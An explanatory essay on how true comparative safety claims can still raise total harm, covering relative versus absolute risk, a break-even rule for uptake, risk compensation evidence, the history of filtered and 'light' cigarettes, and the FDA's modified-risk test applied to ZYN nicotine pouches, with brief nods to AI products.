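# When "safer than the alternative" misleads: comparative safety claims about AI products, judged by the tobacco record

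## How a safer product can cause more harm

A comparative safety claim is a statement that one product or practice is less dangerous than another. Tobacco companies have made such claims since at least the 1950s, first for filtered cigarettes and then for "light" ones. US law now has a detailed test for these claims, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied to ZYN nicotine pouches in June 2026. AI companies also make them when they compare their cars with human drivers or their models with a competitor's. Such a claim can be true while total harm goes up, because it concerns only the danger to one user. Total harm also depends on how many people use the product, how they use it and what they would have done without it.

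Gallbladder removal is an example. From 1989 surgeons widely adopted a much safer keyhole version in place of the open operation. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) used discharge records from all 54 acute care hospitals in the state and found that deaths per operation fell by 33%, from 0.84% of patients in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992. Over roughly the same years the rate of operations rose by 28%, and the total number of deaths from gallbladder surgery did not change significantly. The keyhole patients tended to be younger and less acutely ill, which suggests that many of the extra operations were on people who would earlier have put up with their gallstones.

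### Relative and absolute risk

The 33% is a statement about *relative risk*, the risk of one option compared with another. *Absolute risk* is the chance of harm to a person or a population over a stated time or amount of use: here, 0.84% or 0.56% per operation. *Total harm* is the sum over everyone affected. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of a 2001 report on tobacco, gives it as a multiplication: harmfulness per use, times intensity per user, times prevalence of use. A comparative claim normally covers only the harmfulness. Every such claim also has a *baseline*, the thing on the other side of the comparison, which may be an older product, a human, a competitor's product or no use at all. (Total harm leaves benefits out. The extra patients in Maryland took a small risk of death and got rid of their gallstones, and many of them may have thought it a good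 bargain.)

A British drug warning of 1995 is the standard example of how a relative figure can mislead when it travels alone. In October of that year the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government, warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, those containing the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein compared with the previous generation of pills. The warning went out in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and health officials, and to the media. The absolute figures were small. Hansard (1996), the record of proceedings in Parliament, has a health minister giving them as approximately 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on older pills containing levonorgestrel and approximately 30 on the newer ones. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, set the same risks beside two other baselines:

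| Situation | Women with a clot, per 20,000 |
|---|---|
| No pill | 2 |
| Second-generation pill | 3 |
| Third-generation pill | 6 |
| Pregnancy | 12 |

Many women stopped taking the pill altogether. In the following year, by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's figures, there were 26,000 additional conceptions and 13,600 additional abortions, where abortions had been falling. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, gives about 13,000 abortions for England and Wales. The link to the warning rests on timing and on the break in the earlier trend, which is decent evidence though it cannot account for each case. (The cost to the health service is much less certain: the first account has £46 million and the second £4–6 million.)

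The doubling was roughly right. EMEA's *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001), an assessment by the European medicines regulator, put the best estimate of the relative risk at 1.5 to 2.0, which meant 1 to 4 extra deaths per million women-years of use, and advised that current users had no reason to stop. A "100%" increase describes a rise from 3 to 6 in 20,000 and a rise from 3,000 to 6,000 in 20,000 equally well. Someone who wanted to play down the difference could have compared the numbers of women *without* clots, 19,997 and 19,994, and called it a change of 0.015%. Doctors also misunderstand relative risks. In a survey of 150 gynaecologists that Gigerenzer describes, a third did not understand what a 25% risk reduction from breast screening meant. Most of that third thought it meant 250 fewer deaths per 1,000 women, when the best estimate was about 1.

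The choice of baseline mattered as much as the missing absolute numbers. According to The Independent's *Health* feature on the scare, Ann Furedi, who studied its effects, thought the Health Department could have presented the same findings as good news. The effect on a woman's risk of a clot depended on *substitution*, or what replaced her pill. Switching to an older pill halved that risk. Stopping the pill cut it to a third if she did not conceive and doubled it if she did. On the figures in the table, the women who stopped would have had more clots as a group only if more than two in five became pregnant. Most of the damage probably came from unwanted pregnancies, which a comparison of clots does not count.

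### The break-even rule

Simple algebra shows how much extra use it takes to cancel a gain in safety. Suppose an old product carries risk *a* per user and a new one carries a lower risk *b*. Some number of people, *s*, switch from the old product to the new. Another number, *n*, start using the new product who would otherwise have used nothing; their use is called *uptake*. Without the new product these people would suffer harm of *s* × *a*. With it they suffer (*s* + *n*) × *b*. Total harm therefore falls only if (*s* + *n*) × *b* is less than *s* × *a*, and dividing both sides by *s* × *b* gives

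*n*/*s* < *a*/*b* − 1

People who stay with the old product drop out of the sum, since their risk is the same either way.

| The new product is | *a*/*b* | New users per switcher at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% safer | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% safer | 2 | 1 |
| 80% safer | 5 | 4 |
| 95% safer | 20 | 19 |

A product that is 20% safer than the old one does net harm once it draws in more than one newcomer for every four people who switch. A product that is 95% safer would need more than 19 newcomers per switcher, and there may not be enough people. If a fifth of adults use the old product and all of them switch, there are only four other adults per switcher, so total harm has to fall. If only a tenth of the old users switch, 38% of all adults would have to become newcomers to cancel the gain. If the new product is only 80% safer, 8% of adults would be enough, which a popular product could reach.

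The same numbers can be used to estimate the harm from suppressing a true claim. Suppose a regulator or a nervous company suppresses a true claim of "95% safer", and one user stays with the old product as a result. That user's extra harm is *a* − *b*, which equals the harm to 19 newcomers. When the gap in risk is large, suppressing the claim can easily do more harm than making it. With a gap of 20%, the extra harm to four such users equals the harm to one newcomer.

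The risk *b* has to be the risk in real use, including the effect of *complacency*, meaning that people may take less care with a product, or use more of it, because they believe it is safer. A product that is 80% safer in tests but only 50% safer in people's hands breaks even at one newcomer per switcher instead of four. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains a related distinction that economists who study accident law make between a driver's activity level, which is the number of miles driven, and care level, which is the caution taken per mile. A belief in safety can shift both.

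Some people who move from the old product to the new one should not be counted as switchers, because they would otherwise have quit. The National Academies chapter lists three ways that lower perceived danger can add users: people start, people who would have stopped carry on, and people who had stopped come back. All of them count in *n*, because they would otherwise have used neither product. Someone who would have quit later is a mixed case, but if harm builds up evenly over the years, the rule still works with years in place of people. For example, someone who would have smoked for one more year and then quit, but instead takes up a product that is 95% safer, is better off unless they use it for more than 20 years.

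*Dual use*, meaning use of the new product alongside the riskier one, reduces the gain. Suppose a smoker adopts a product that is 80% safer and cuts cigarettes by half. If harm is proportional to use, an assumption that overstates the gain for some diseases, the total is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 of the old risk, a gain of 30% rather than the advertised 80%. A smoker who cuts cigarettes by only a fifth gains nothing, and one who does not cut down at all has 20% more risk than before.

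For cars or chatbots, it is often easier to count miles or conversations than people. If harm per use falls by a fraction *R*, total harm returns to its original level when use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *R*). A 65% cut is cancelled when use reaches about 2.9 times its original level, and an 80% cut when it reaches 5 times.

The gallbladder figures do not fit this calculation exactly. It would take growth of about 50% to cancel a 33% cut in deaths per operation, but the operation rate grew by only 28%. Multiplying 0.67 by 1.28 gives 0.86, so total deaths should have fallen by about 14%. Maryland had a little under five million people, which implies roughly 60 or 70 deaths a year, and a drop of nine or ten would be hard to tell from chance. It is safer to conclude that the growth in operations offset more than half of the gain, and perhaps all of it.

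A comparative claim can be true even when the safer product increases total harm. The keyhole operation was safer than the open one, and a patient who needed one or the other could rely on that comparison. Judging total harm also requires knowing how many people switched and from what, how many would otherwise have used nothing, and how the product performs in ordinary use.

### Evidence on complacency

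Whether people become less careful when products become safer is an empirical question that researchers have argued over for half a century, usually under the name "risk compensation". The economist Sam Peltzman began the modern dispute in 1975 with a study of safety features that the US government had made compulsory in cars in the mid to late 1960s. These were seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In a companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers. On this account, people inside cars were safer, but extra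 deaths among people outside them offset the gain.

The claim of a complete offset has not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other researchers' findings that seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. According to the 2001 National Academies chapter, a substantial literature had refuted Peltzman's result: drivers did speed more, but deaths and injuries fell on balance. One of the studies it cites found a partial offset. Air bags cut car fatalities by between 13.8 and 26.1%, but deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car rose.

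Recent work on driver-assistance systems supports the same conclusion. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) found that these systems reduce a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14%, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. The figures come from actual travel, so they include the effects of any carelessness the systems cause. But the effect on driver behavior seems to vary by feature. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* reports that drivers with lane-departure and forward-collision warnings sped 5.34% more often than drivers without them, while drivers with blind-spot detection sped 9.34% less often. Both gaps widened month by month.

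Risk compensation is harder to find outside driving. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists reckless. Eighteen did not support the idea, three were mixed, and two, both from one laboratory, supported it. Many of the 18 are weak tests, because cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets. Only three studies in the review observed the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none of the three supported the idea. Mantzari and colleagues (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, examined systematic reviews on helmets, HIV prevention and the HPV vaccine. They found no sign of population-level risk compensation and proposed abandoning the concept, although they acknowledged that it remains contested for driving. *Risk compensation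 in times of COVID-19*, a rapid review of mask-wearing and distance, was written partly in reply, to "nuance the discussion". On uptake, the National Academies chapter mentions four studies of schools that handed out condoms, which found little evidence that more students had sex as a result.

Complacency seems to depend on circumstances. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund that named four: whether people can see the safety measure, what they think it does for them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. Visibility matters a good deal for advertised products, because a safety claim in an advertisement is meant to be noticed. A stronger guard rail, by contrast, protects drivers who have never noticed it, and the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, whom the National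 Academies chapter quotes, found no measurable change in behaviour where safety measures were largely invisible to the user. Smokers also had a motive and the means to respond, and the chapter likens drivers who speed in safer cars to smokers who drew harder on low-tar cigarettes.

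## Filtered and "light" cigarettes

In the early 1950s, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, US cigarette companies began adding filters and advertising them as protection. Brands sold as "light" or "low tar" followed, and they kept those labels until a federal ban took effect in 2010. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), known as Monograph 13, found that measured tar had fallen by more than 60% in fifty years with no sign of a benefit to public health. Three failures explain this. Tar was measured by a machine, and the results did not reflect what smokers inhaled. The promise of lower tar gave people who were thinking of quitting a reason to keep smoking. The official test also gave the tar figure authority.

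### From filters to lights

The early advertisements made health claims openly. Viceroy promised "Double-Barreled Health Protection", and L&M was "Just What the Dr. Ordered". When Philip Morris launched a new Parliament filter in 1958, it filled a New York hotel with bubbling test tubes and staff in white coats. Consultants later advised the companies to imply health through imagery instead, because explicit claims reminded smokers that they had reason to worry.

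Tar figures soon became a selling point. In 1957 *Reader's Digest* published tar and nicotine measurements that favoured Kent, and according to a 1980 industry history quoted in Monograph 13, Kent's sales rose tenfold in 90 days. Competitors responded by cutting tar in what the trade called the "tar derby". Marlboro fell from 34 mg per cigarette in 1957 to 19 mg in 1961. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped companies from advertising tar figures in 1960, and tar in some brands later rose again. Kent went from 14 mg in 1961 to 19 mg in 1966. Whether or not lower tar figures benefited smokers, companies had less reason to reduce tar once they could not advertise it. Regulators have to consider this effect too when they suppress comparisons.

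In March 1966, the FTC reversed itself and let companies state tar and nicotine figures if they used a standard machine test and made no health claim alongside them. Most health officials supported the change because they believed less tar would mean less cancer. By the FTC's counts, cigarettes with 15 mg of tar or less rose from about 2% of US sales in 1967 to about 80% in the late 1990s.

### What the machine measured

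The smoking machine drew a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette burned down to a fixed butt length. A pad caught the particles in the smoke, and tar is those particles minus their water and nicotine. Industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and of similar size. Across 32 studies that the National Cancer Institute cites, smokers took an average puff of 43 ml and waited an average of 34 seconds between puffs. A smoker with those habits draws roughly twice as much smoke per minute as the machine did.

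A manufacturer could lower the machine's reading without changing the tobacco much. Faster-burning paper reduced the number of puffs the machine took before the cigarette burned down to the butt. A longer overwrap, the paper band around the filter, also reduced the number of puffs because the machine stopped 3 mm short of it, though a smoker could keep going and burn the tobacco under the band. In twelve best-selling Canadian brands, the number of machine puffs per cigarette fell from 9.8 to 8.8 between 1969 and 1974.

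The most important change was ventilation. Manufacturers put one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end, where the machine's holder did not cover them. Air drawn in through the holes diluted the smoke in each puff. On a cigarette with 83% ventilation, a machine puff was 83% air.

Smokers could undo the dilution by taking a bigger puff. If a fraction *d* of each puff is air, the puff has to be 1/(1 − *d*) times as large to carry the same amount of smoke. The monograph gives these examples, starting from the machine's 35 ml:

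| Cigarette | Air in each puff | Puff needed to cancel the dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro (regular) | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Someone who normally took 45 ml puffs would need about 60 ml from a Marlboro Light, which is still easy. The formula probably overstates the effort, because the share of air coming through the holes falls when a smoker draws faster. Bigger puffs were also comfortable, because diluted smoke is less harsh and the holes make the cigarette easier to draw on. But a Carlton would require 206 ml puffs, which nobody takes, so a Carlton smoker who wanted a full dose of nicotine had to do something else as well.

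One option was to cover the holes. David Burns, the monograph's senior scientific editor, told CancerNetwork that they sat "exactly where smokers can block them with their lips or their fingers". Blocking became the best-known part of the story, but it mattered mainly for the lowest-tar brands. In experiments that measured carbon monoxide in smokers' breath, it raised their exposure by 239% with Carlton and 44% with Now, another ultra-low brand, but made no significant difference with two Virginia Slims brands or with Marlboro Lights. Researchers disagree about how often smokers blocked the holes. Studies of tar stains on discarded filters, which can't be used to distinguish slight from heavy blocking, found signs of it on more than half. An industry study that looked for traces of saliva, and so missed blocking by fingers, found it on 15% of British butts.

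Smokers could also smoke more often. In a large American Cancer Society study begun in 1959, people who switched to lower-yield brands smoked more cigarettes per day than they had before. Other studies found no increase, or a decrease.

Researchers call this *compensation*, and the best test of it is to follow smokers who change brands by choice. One study measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in blood samples taken from 197 smokers six years apart. Sixty-two of them had switched to cigarettes with a nicotine rating that was on average 38% lower. Their cotinine fell by about 20%, but they also smoked about 20% fewer cigarettes, and cotinine per cigarette did not change. A British study of 599 men over 13 years also found no difference in nicotine intake between those who had switched to lower-yield brands and those who had not. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly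 steady ratio, so smokers who maintain their nicotine intake also maintain their tar intake. Hecht's *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens* reports that smokers of regular, light and ultralight cigarettes took in similar amounts of lung carcinogens.

The evidence for this first failure is strong, since machine tests, blood samples and the companies' own experiments gave consistent results. The main exception is ultra-low cigarettes, which few people smoked. Some studies found about 30% less cotinine in those who did.

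### Lung cancer

If lights had reduced the tar that reached people's lungs, smokers' risk of lung cancer should have fallen. The American Cancer Society started two very large studies, one in 1959 and one in 1982. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much lower tar ratings, but they had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for cigarettes per day and years of smoking.

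Studies that compared different smokers at the same time often gave a different answer. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* combined 14 estimates and put the risk of lung cancer 42% higher in the highest-tar groups than in the lowest, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 71%. Thun and Burns, in *Health impact of "reduced yield" cigarettes*, noted that some studies had found a lower risk of lung cancer but not of other diseases. People who chose lights worried more about their health, and some may have quit during the study without the researchers knowing, which could explain part of the gap. If lights lead people to smoke more cigarettes, adjusting for cigarettes per day also removes part of the harm the study is meant to measure.

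Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, largely reconciled these results. They counted deaths from lung cancer over six years in the 1982 study, which covered 364,239 men and 576,535 women aged 30 or over. About 225,000 of them were current smokers. Smokers of unfiltered cigarettes with 22 mg of tar or more had the highest risk, which was 44% higher for men and 64% higher for women than the risk for smokers of medium-tar (15 to 21 mg) filter brands. Among filter cigarettes, the tar rating made no detectable difference. Smokers of very low-tar brands (7 mg or less) died of lung cancer at about the same rate as smokers of medium-tar ones.

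So the early switch from strong unfiltered cigarettes to filtered ones may have helped somewhat, but the later switch from regular filters to lights apparently did not. Comparing the highest-tar group with the lowest combines the effects of both switches. Harris and his co-authors knew only which brand each person smoked in 1982, and many people on lights had smoked stronger cigarettes for years before. That could hide a modest benefit for people who had only ever smoked lights.

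Light cigarettes may even have made adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, more common. It usually grows in the outer parts of the lung, while squamous cell carcinoma tends to start in the large central airways. *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes* reports about one adenocarcinoma for every 18 squamous cancers in 1950, and one for every 1.3 in 1995. The usual explanation, given in *Diagnosing Lung Cancer*, is that smokers drew diluted smoke deeper into their lungs, and filters let through smaller particles, which travel further. Smoke also came to contain more nitrosamines, which cause adenocarcinoma in animals.

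In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, but found only suggestive evidence that ventilated filters were a cause. In 2017 Song and colleagues argued in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* that filter ventilation had contributed to the rise and that the FDA should consider banning it.

This part of the case is still uncertain because ventilation, tobacco blends and smoking habits all changed over the same decades, and air pollution may also play a part. The ratio would also shift if filters protected somewhat against squamous cancer but not against adenocarcinoma. *Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk*, a Japanese study of 356 patients and 162 other smokers, found lower risks of both cancers in men who had only ever smoked filter cigarettes, with the larger reduction for squamous cancer.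 Among men under 54, however, filter smokers had a higher risk of adenocarcinoma.

### Switching instead of quitting

Many smokers switched to light cigarettes for their health. In a 1987 national survey, 44% of smokers said they had at some point switched to a low-tar brand hoping to lower their risk. In a later national survey, about 40% of people who smoked lights and 60% of those who smoked ultra-lights said they chose these brands "to reduce the risks of smoking without having to give up smoking". Some also considered them a step toward quitting, including 30% of those who smoked lights and 49% of those who smoked ultra-lights.

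The word "light" on the packet seems to have mattered more to smokers than the tar rating. Only 3% of smokers could give their brand's tar rating to within 2 mg. When researchers asked how many light cigarettes would deliver as much tar as one regular, about half did not know, about 40% said two or more, and fewer than 10% correctly said one.

Light cigarettes did not help people quit smoking. A 1986 national study of adults who had ever smoked found that those on low-yield brands were less likely to have quit. This is weak evidence, since people who tried to quit and failed may have settled for lights. US Air Force recruits, who were not allowed to smoke during basic training, provide a better comparison. A year later, 12.5% of those who had earlier switched to lower tar for their health were still not smoking, against 11.1% of the others, a difference well within chance. The switchers ate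 better, took fewer risks and considered themselves less addicted, so more of them should have stayed off cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute took the lack of any advantage as a sign that switching had weakened their motivation to quit.

That is a reasonable inference, but nobody ran a trial that kept lights away from one group of would-be quitters. There is good evidence that smokers used lights as a substitute for quitting, though no one knows how many would otherwise have quit.

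The number need not have been large to matter. If lights were no safer than regular cigarettes, *a*/*b* in the break-even rule is 1, and the number of extra users that can be absorbed is zero. Every person who would have quit but smoked lights instead was a net loss. Suppose that lights did carry a real advantage, as large as the 42% gap in the meta-analysis. Then the break-even figure is 0.42, so one smoker kept from quitting would cancel the gain from about 2.4 who switched from the strongest cigarettes. (This covers lung cancer only, and it ignores the risk that former smokers still carry.)

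### What the companies knew

The companies knew about compensation early. In 1975 a Philip Morris researcher reported that people smoking Marlboro Lights took in as much smoke as they did from regular Marlboros. A 1977 British American Tobacco document included the question "should we 'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables?", meaning the published rankings of brands by tar. In 1984 the same company's researchers proposed, "irrespective of the ethics involved", designs that would let smokers get much more than the machine did.

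Some people in the industry thought they had nothing to disclose. A 1974 Philip Morris memo argued that the government plainly knew smokers varied their intake, since it advised them to take fewer puffs, and that published papers said the same. The argument has some merit, because outside scientists had been writing about compensation for years and public health officials went on recommending low-tar brands anyway. But the companies had much better data on how people smoked their products.

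The US Justice Department sued the major tobacco companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written mainly for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. She found that they had falsely sold light and low-tar brands as less harmful "in order to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues". She also found that they knew the claim was untrue and had not told regulators all they knew about compensation. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

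Lempert, Popova and colleagues (2017) quote some of Kessler's findings on intent in *Because PMI has not demonstrated that IQOS is associated with lower risks*, a submission opposing a later Philip Morris product. James Morgan, who managed the Marlboro brand from 1969 to 1972 and later ran the company, said Philip Morris chose the phrase "lower tar and nicotine" deliberately. Its own research had shown that consumers took the words to mean a healthier cigarette. Kessler also found that the companies knew many anxious smokers would treat the low-tar claim as a reason or an excuse not to quit.

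When the Harris study came out in 2004, industry representatives told reporters that manufacturers had never claimed light cigarettes were safer, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Kessler's findings refute this defence, even without the advertisements of the 1950s. The companies had checked what smokers would understand, so they did not need to use the word "safer".

### The official test

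The FTC wanted its test to provide a standard measurement for comparing brands, as benchmarks are supposed to do for chatbots. It never meant the test to imitate a human smoker. It did not require companies to print the figures, and it never defined "light". But advertisements gave the ratings as "by FTC method", so a reader could easily conclude that the government vouched for them. According to the FTC's notice withdrawing the 1966 policy (Federal Register, 2008), the agency had been telling consumers not to trust the tar numbers while cigarette advertisements implied that it endorsed them.

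Companies also used the policy to defend themselves in court. In *Altria Group v. Good*, smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris and its parent company under a state consumer law for deceptive marketing of light cigarettes. Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the FTC had required tar disclosures and had authorised words such as "light" as shorthand for the test results. Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner, called this wrong, and the federal government filed a brief supporting the smokers. In December 2008 the court ruled five to four that federal law did not block the suit, but it did not decide whether the marketing had been deceptive.

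By then the FTC had voted 4–0 to drop the policy. SCOTUSblog's *A second blow to tobacco appeal* reported that the FTC had proposed the change that July, while the case was pending. Of the 36 comments it received, 27 were in favour and seven against, including four from the big manufacturers. Philip Morris warned that companies would start using rival tests, which would bring back the tar derby and confuse smokers further. Some companies suggested disclaimers such as "results may vary". The FTC replied that a flawed test did not help anyone make an informed choice, and that any figures companies still printed would have to be truthful and not misleading. It said it would not allow "its stamp of approval" on a confusing test. In 1994 it had first asked the National Cancer Institute to look into the problem.

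The official test's effect on smokers' behavior is harder to establish than the other two failures. Most smokers did not know their tar number, and only 14% in one survey used such numbers to judge safety, although 56% of those who smoked the lowest-tar brands did. Morgan thought that marketing shaped people's beliefs about tar more than the FTC figures did. But the test supplied the ranges behind "light" and "ultra-light", so it affected even smokers who never read a rating. There is solid evidence that companies relied on the test in court, but nobody has shown how many fewer light cigarettes they would have sold without it.

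### After the words were banned

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 banned "light", "mild", "low" and similar words from June 2010, unless the FDA approved the claim under section 911. The European Union had introduced a similar ban in 2003. Borland and colleagues (2008) surveyed smokers in Britain and three other countries before and after it. British smokers' belief in the benefits of light cigarettes fell at first and then partly recovered. By 2005 the overall drop was no larger than in the United States, where the words were still allowed.

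US manufacturers replaced the banned words with colours. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and Marlboro Ultra Lights became Marlboro Silver. Before the change, Philip Morris put notices on packs telling customers which colour to ask for. Connolly and Alpert (2014), in *Has the tobacco industry evaded the FDA's ban on "Light" cigarette descriptors?*, found that the new colour names matched the old ranges of filter ventilation. A year after the ban, 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand, and 68% could correctly name its pack colour. Sales of the former lights had not changed.

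## The FDA's test for reduced-risk claims and the ZYN decision

Section 911 of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars tobacco companies from making a *modified risk claim*, a claim that a product carries less risk than another tobacco product or exposes users to less of a harmful substance, until the FDA has agreed to it. Congress added the section in 2009, after half a century of filtered and light cigarettes. The company must supply proof that covers the health of the whole population as well as that of the person using the product.

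Permission to make a claim is separate from permission to sell. Another provision, section 910, requires the FDA's authorisation before a new tobacco product can go on the market. ZYN, a small pouch of nicotine and flavouring that users hold in the mouth, received that authorisation on 16 January 2025. Its maker, Swedish Match, which is owned by Philip Morris International, had applied in April 2024 to advertise ZYN as less dangerous than cigarettes, and the FDA (2026) announced its agreement on 30 June 2026. So for more than 17 months Swedish Match could sell ZYN to smokers but could not advertise it as safer than smoking.

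### What counts as a claim

The definition in the U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products* is broad. It covers any label or advertisement that represents "explicitly or implicitly" that a product is less harmful than another one on the market, contains less of some substance, or is free of it. The words "light", "mild" and "low" count automatically. So does any other action towards consumers, "through the media or otherwise", that would reasonably lead them to believe the product is less dangerous. An executive's television interview could qualify. A law against explicit claims alone would have missed the imagery that cigarette companies turned to after the early 1950s. (There is an exception for smokeless products, which can call themselves "smoke-free" without triggering the law.)

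An applicant must give the FDA all its research on the product's health effects, including unfavourable results, and data on how consumers actually use the product. If a claim compares two products, the FDA may require a representative baseline, such as the average of the three leading brands, and may require the advertisement to name the baseline and state the percentage difference. The FDA must withdraw its permission if the claim stops being valid, for instance because the comparison product has become safer.

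### Two routes to permission

To claim lower risk, a company must show under subsection (g)(1) that its product, "as it is actually used by consumers", will significantly reduce harm and disease among individual tobacco users. It must also show that the product will benefit the health of the population as a whole, including people who do not use tobacco. Light cigarettes would have failed the first requirement, because their tar ratings came from a machine.

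Subsection (g)(2) is for companies that cannot yet show that their product reduces disease, which may take decades of follow-up. They may claim only that the product contains less of a substance or exposes users to less of it. The substance must be harmful, the reduction must be substantial, and users must not take in much more of other harmful substances. The company must also show that later studies are "reasonably likely" to find a real fall in illness or death. In its *Scientific Review of Modified Risk Tobacco Product Application (MRTPA)* for a low-nicotine cigarette, the FDA called this "a lower standard" than (g)(1).

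One condition of the easier route is rather odd. The company has to test its ads on consumers and show that the ads won't mislead them into believing that the product is less harmful, or that anyone has demonstrated this. Yet the FDA can't grant the order unless it thinks a reduction in disease is reasonably likely. People who hear that a product exposes them to fewer toxic chemicals will naturally conclude that it is less harmful, which is presumably why a company would advertise the lower exposure.

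On either route, subsection (g)(4) requires the FDA to consider the relative risk to individuals, the chance that people who would otherwise have stopped using tobacco will switch to the new product, and the chance that non-users will start. The FDA must also compare the product with approved stop-smoking medicines and consider evidence and comments from outsiders. Subsection (h)(1) also requires advertising to enable the public to understand the claim and its significance "in the context of total health".

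These requirements come down to six questions, which together make up the FDA test:

1. Is the claim true of the product as people actually use it? (subsection (g)(1))
2. Will users of the riskier product switch fully? (also (g)(1), since the benefit depends on actual use)
3. Will people who would otherwise quit or abstain take it up? ((g)(4)(B) and (C))
4. How does it compare with the safest option available? ((g)(4)(D))
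5. Do people grasp the risk that remains? ((h)(1))
6. Does anyone monitor the result, under permission that expires or that the regulator can withdraw? ((h)(4), (i) and (j))

The law does not specify how many smokers must switch to a product to offset each teenager who starts using it. In the ZYN case, the FDA weighed the two qualitatively, without estimating how many of either to expect.

### Is ZYN less dangerous than cigarettes?

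The order covers twenty products, in ten flavours and two strengths. It lets Swedish Match advertise that "using ZYN instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk" of lung cancer, mouth cancer, heart disease, stroke, emphysema and chronic bronchitis. The evidence is in the FDA's 48-page *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026). Cindy Chang, a branch chief in the FDA's population health division, signed the review the day before the order.

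Nobody has run a long-term study of nicotine pouches, which are too new. The FDA relied instead on Swedish snus, a moist tobacco that also comes in pouches, which researchers have followed for decades. These are the main figures it used:

| Disease | Cigarette smokers compared with people who never smoked | Snus users compared with non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth cancer | about 11 times the risk | 0.90 times (95% interval 0.74 to 1.09) |
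| Lung cancer | 25 times the risk of death | 0.8 times (0.5 to 1.3) |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 2.5 to 3 times the risk of death | 1.27 times the risk of death (1.15 to 1.41) |
| Stroke | twice the risk of death | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.17) |
| Emphysema and chronic bronchitis | 22 to 25 times the risk of death | no association found |

Several public commenters objected that snus studies cannot establish anything about ZYN. The FDA replied that people use the two products in the same way and that ZYN contains fewer toxic substances than snus. The laboratory tested ZYN for 42 harmful or potentially harmful chemicals, and 36 were below the level it could measure. Those 36 included two potent carcinogens that were measurable in snus. Neither product involves burning or inhaling anything, which is how cigarettes do most of their damage to the lungs.

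Swedish Match also submitted a new study of 198 healthy adults in Sweden who smoked, used snus, used the company's pouches or used none of these. After two weeks, the pouch users' blood and urine looked much like those of people who used no tobacco, apart from the nicotine. The study offers modest support because only about 65% of the pouch users were on ZYN, their pouches were stronger on average than the American ones, and the researchers did not adjust for other differences between the groups. The FDA's pharmacology reviewers disregarded the study.

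Even so, the claim itself is the best-supported part of the application. The gap in lung cancer and emphysema risk is so large that only an enormous error in applying the snus evidence to ZYN could close it. The claim is weakest for heart disease, because snus users had a 27% higher rate of cardiovascular death, though another analysis found no significant increase in heart attacks. By the worse figure, the extra risk from snus is 0.27, compared with 1.5 to 2 for smoking. Under the break-even rule, cardiovascular deaths would then rise only if there were more than about 4.6 to 6.4 newcomers for each smoker who switches. For lung cancer, there would be no practical limit on the number of newcomers.

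The wording is also cautious. "Lower risk" would be true of a 5% reduction or a 95% one, so a smoker learns that the risk is lower but not by how much. The words "instead of" limit the claim to people who give up cigarettes, so whether it holds in actual use depends on how many users do so.

### Do smokers switch?

The evidence on switching comes from a study that Swedish Match had already submitted to get ZYN on the market. In one part, 1,266 ZYN users were surveyed about their past and present tobacco use. Of these, 42.0% had smoked before they took up ZYN, and 15.1% smoked at the time of the survey, typically five or six months later. If their answers are accurate, nearly two-thirds of the smokers had stopped.

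That figure is probably too favorable to ZYN. The survey relied on memory. It also covered people who were using ZYN, so it would have missed most smokers who had tried it, disliked it and gone back to cigarettes.

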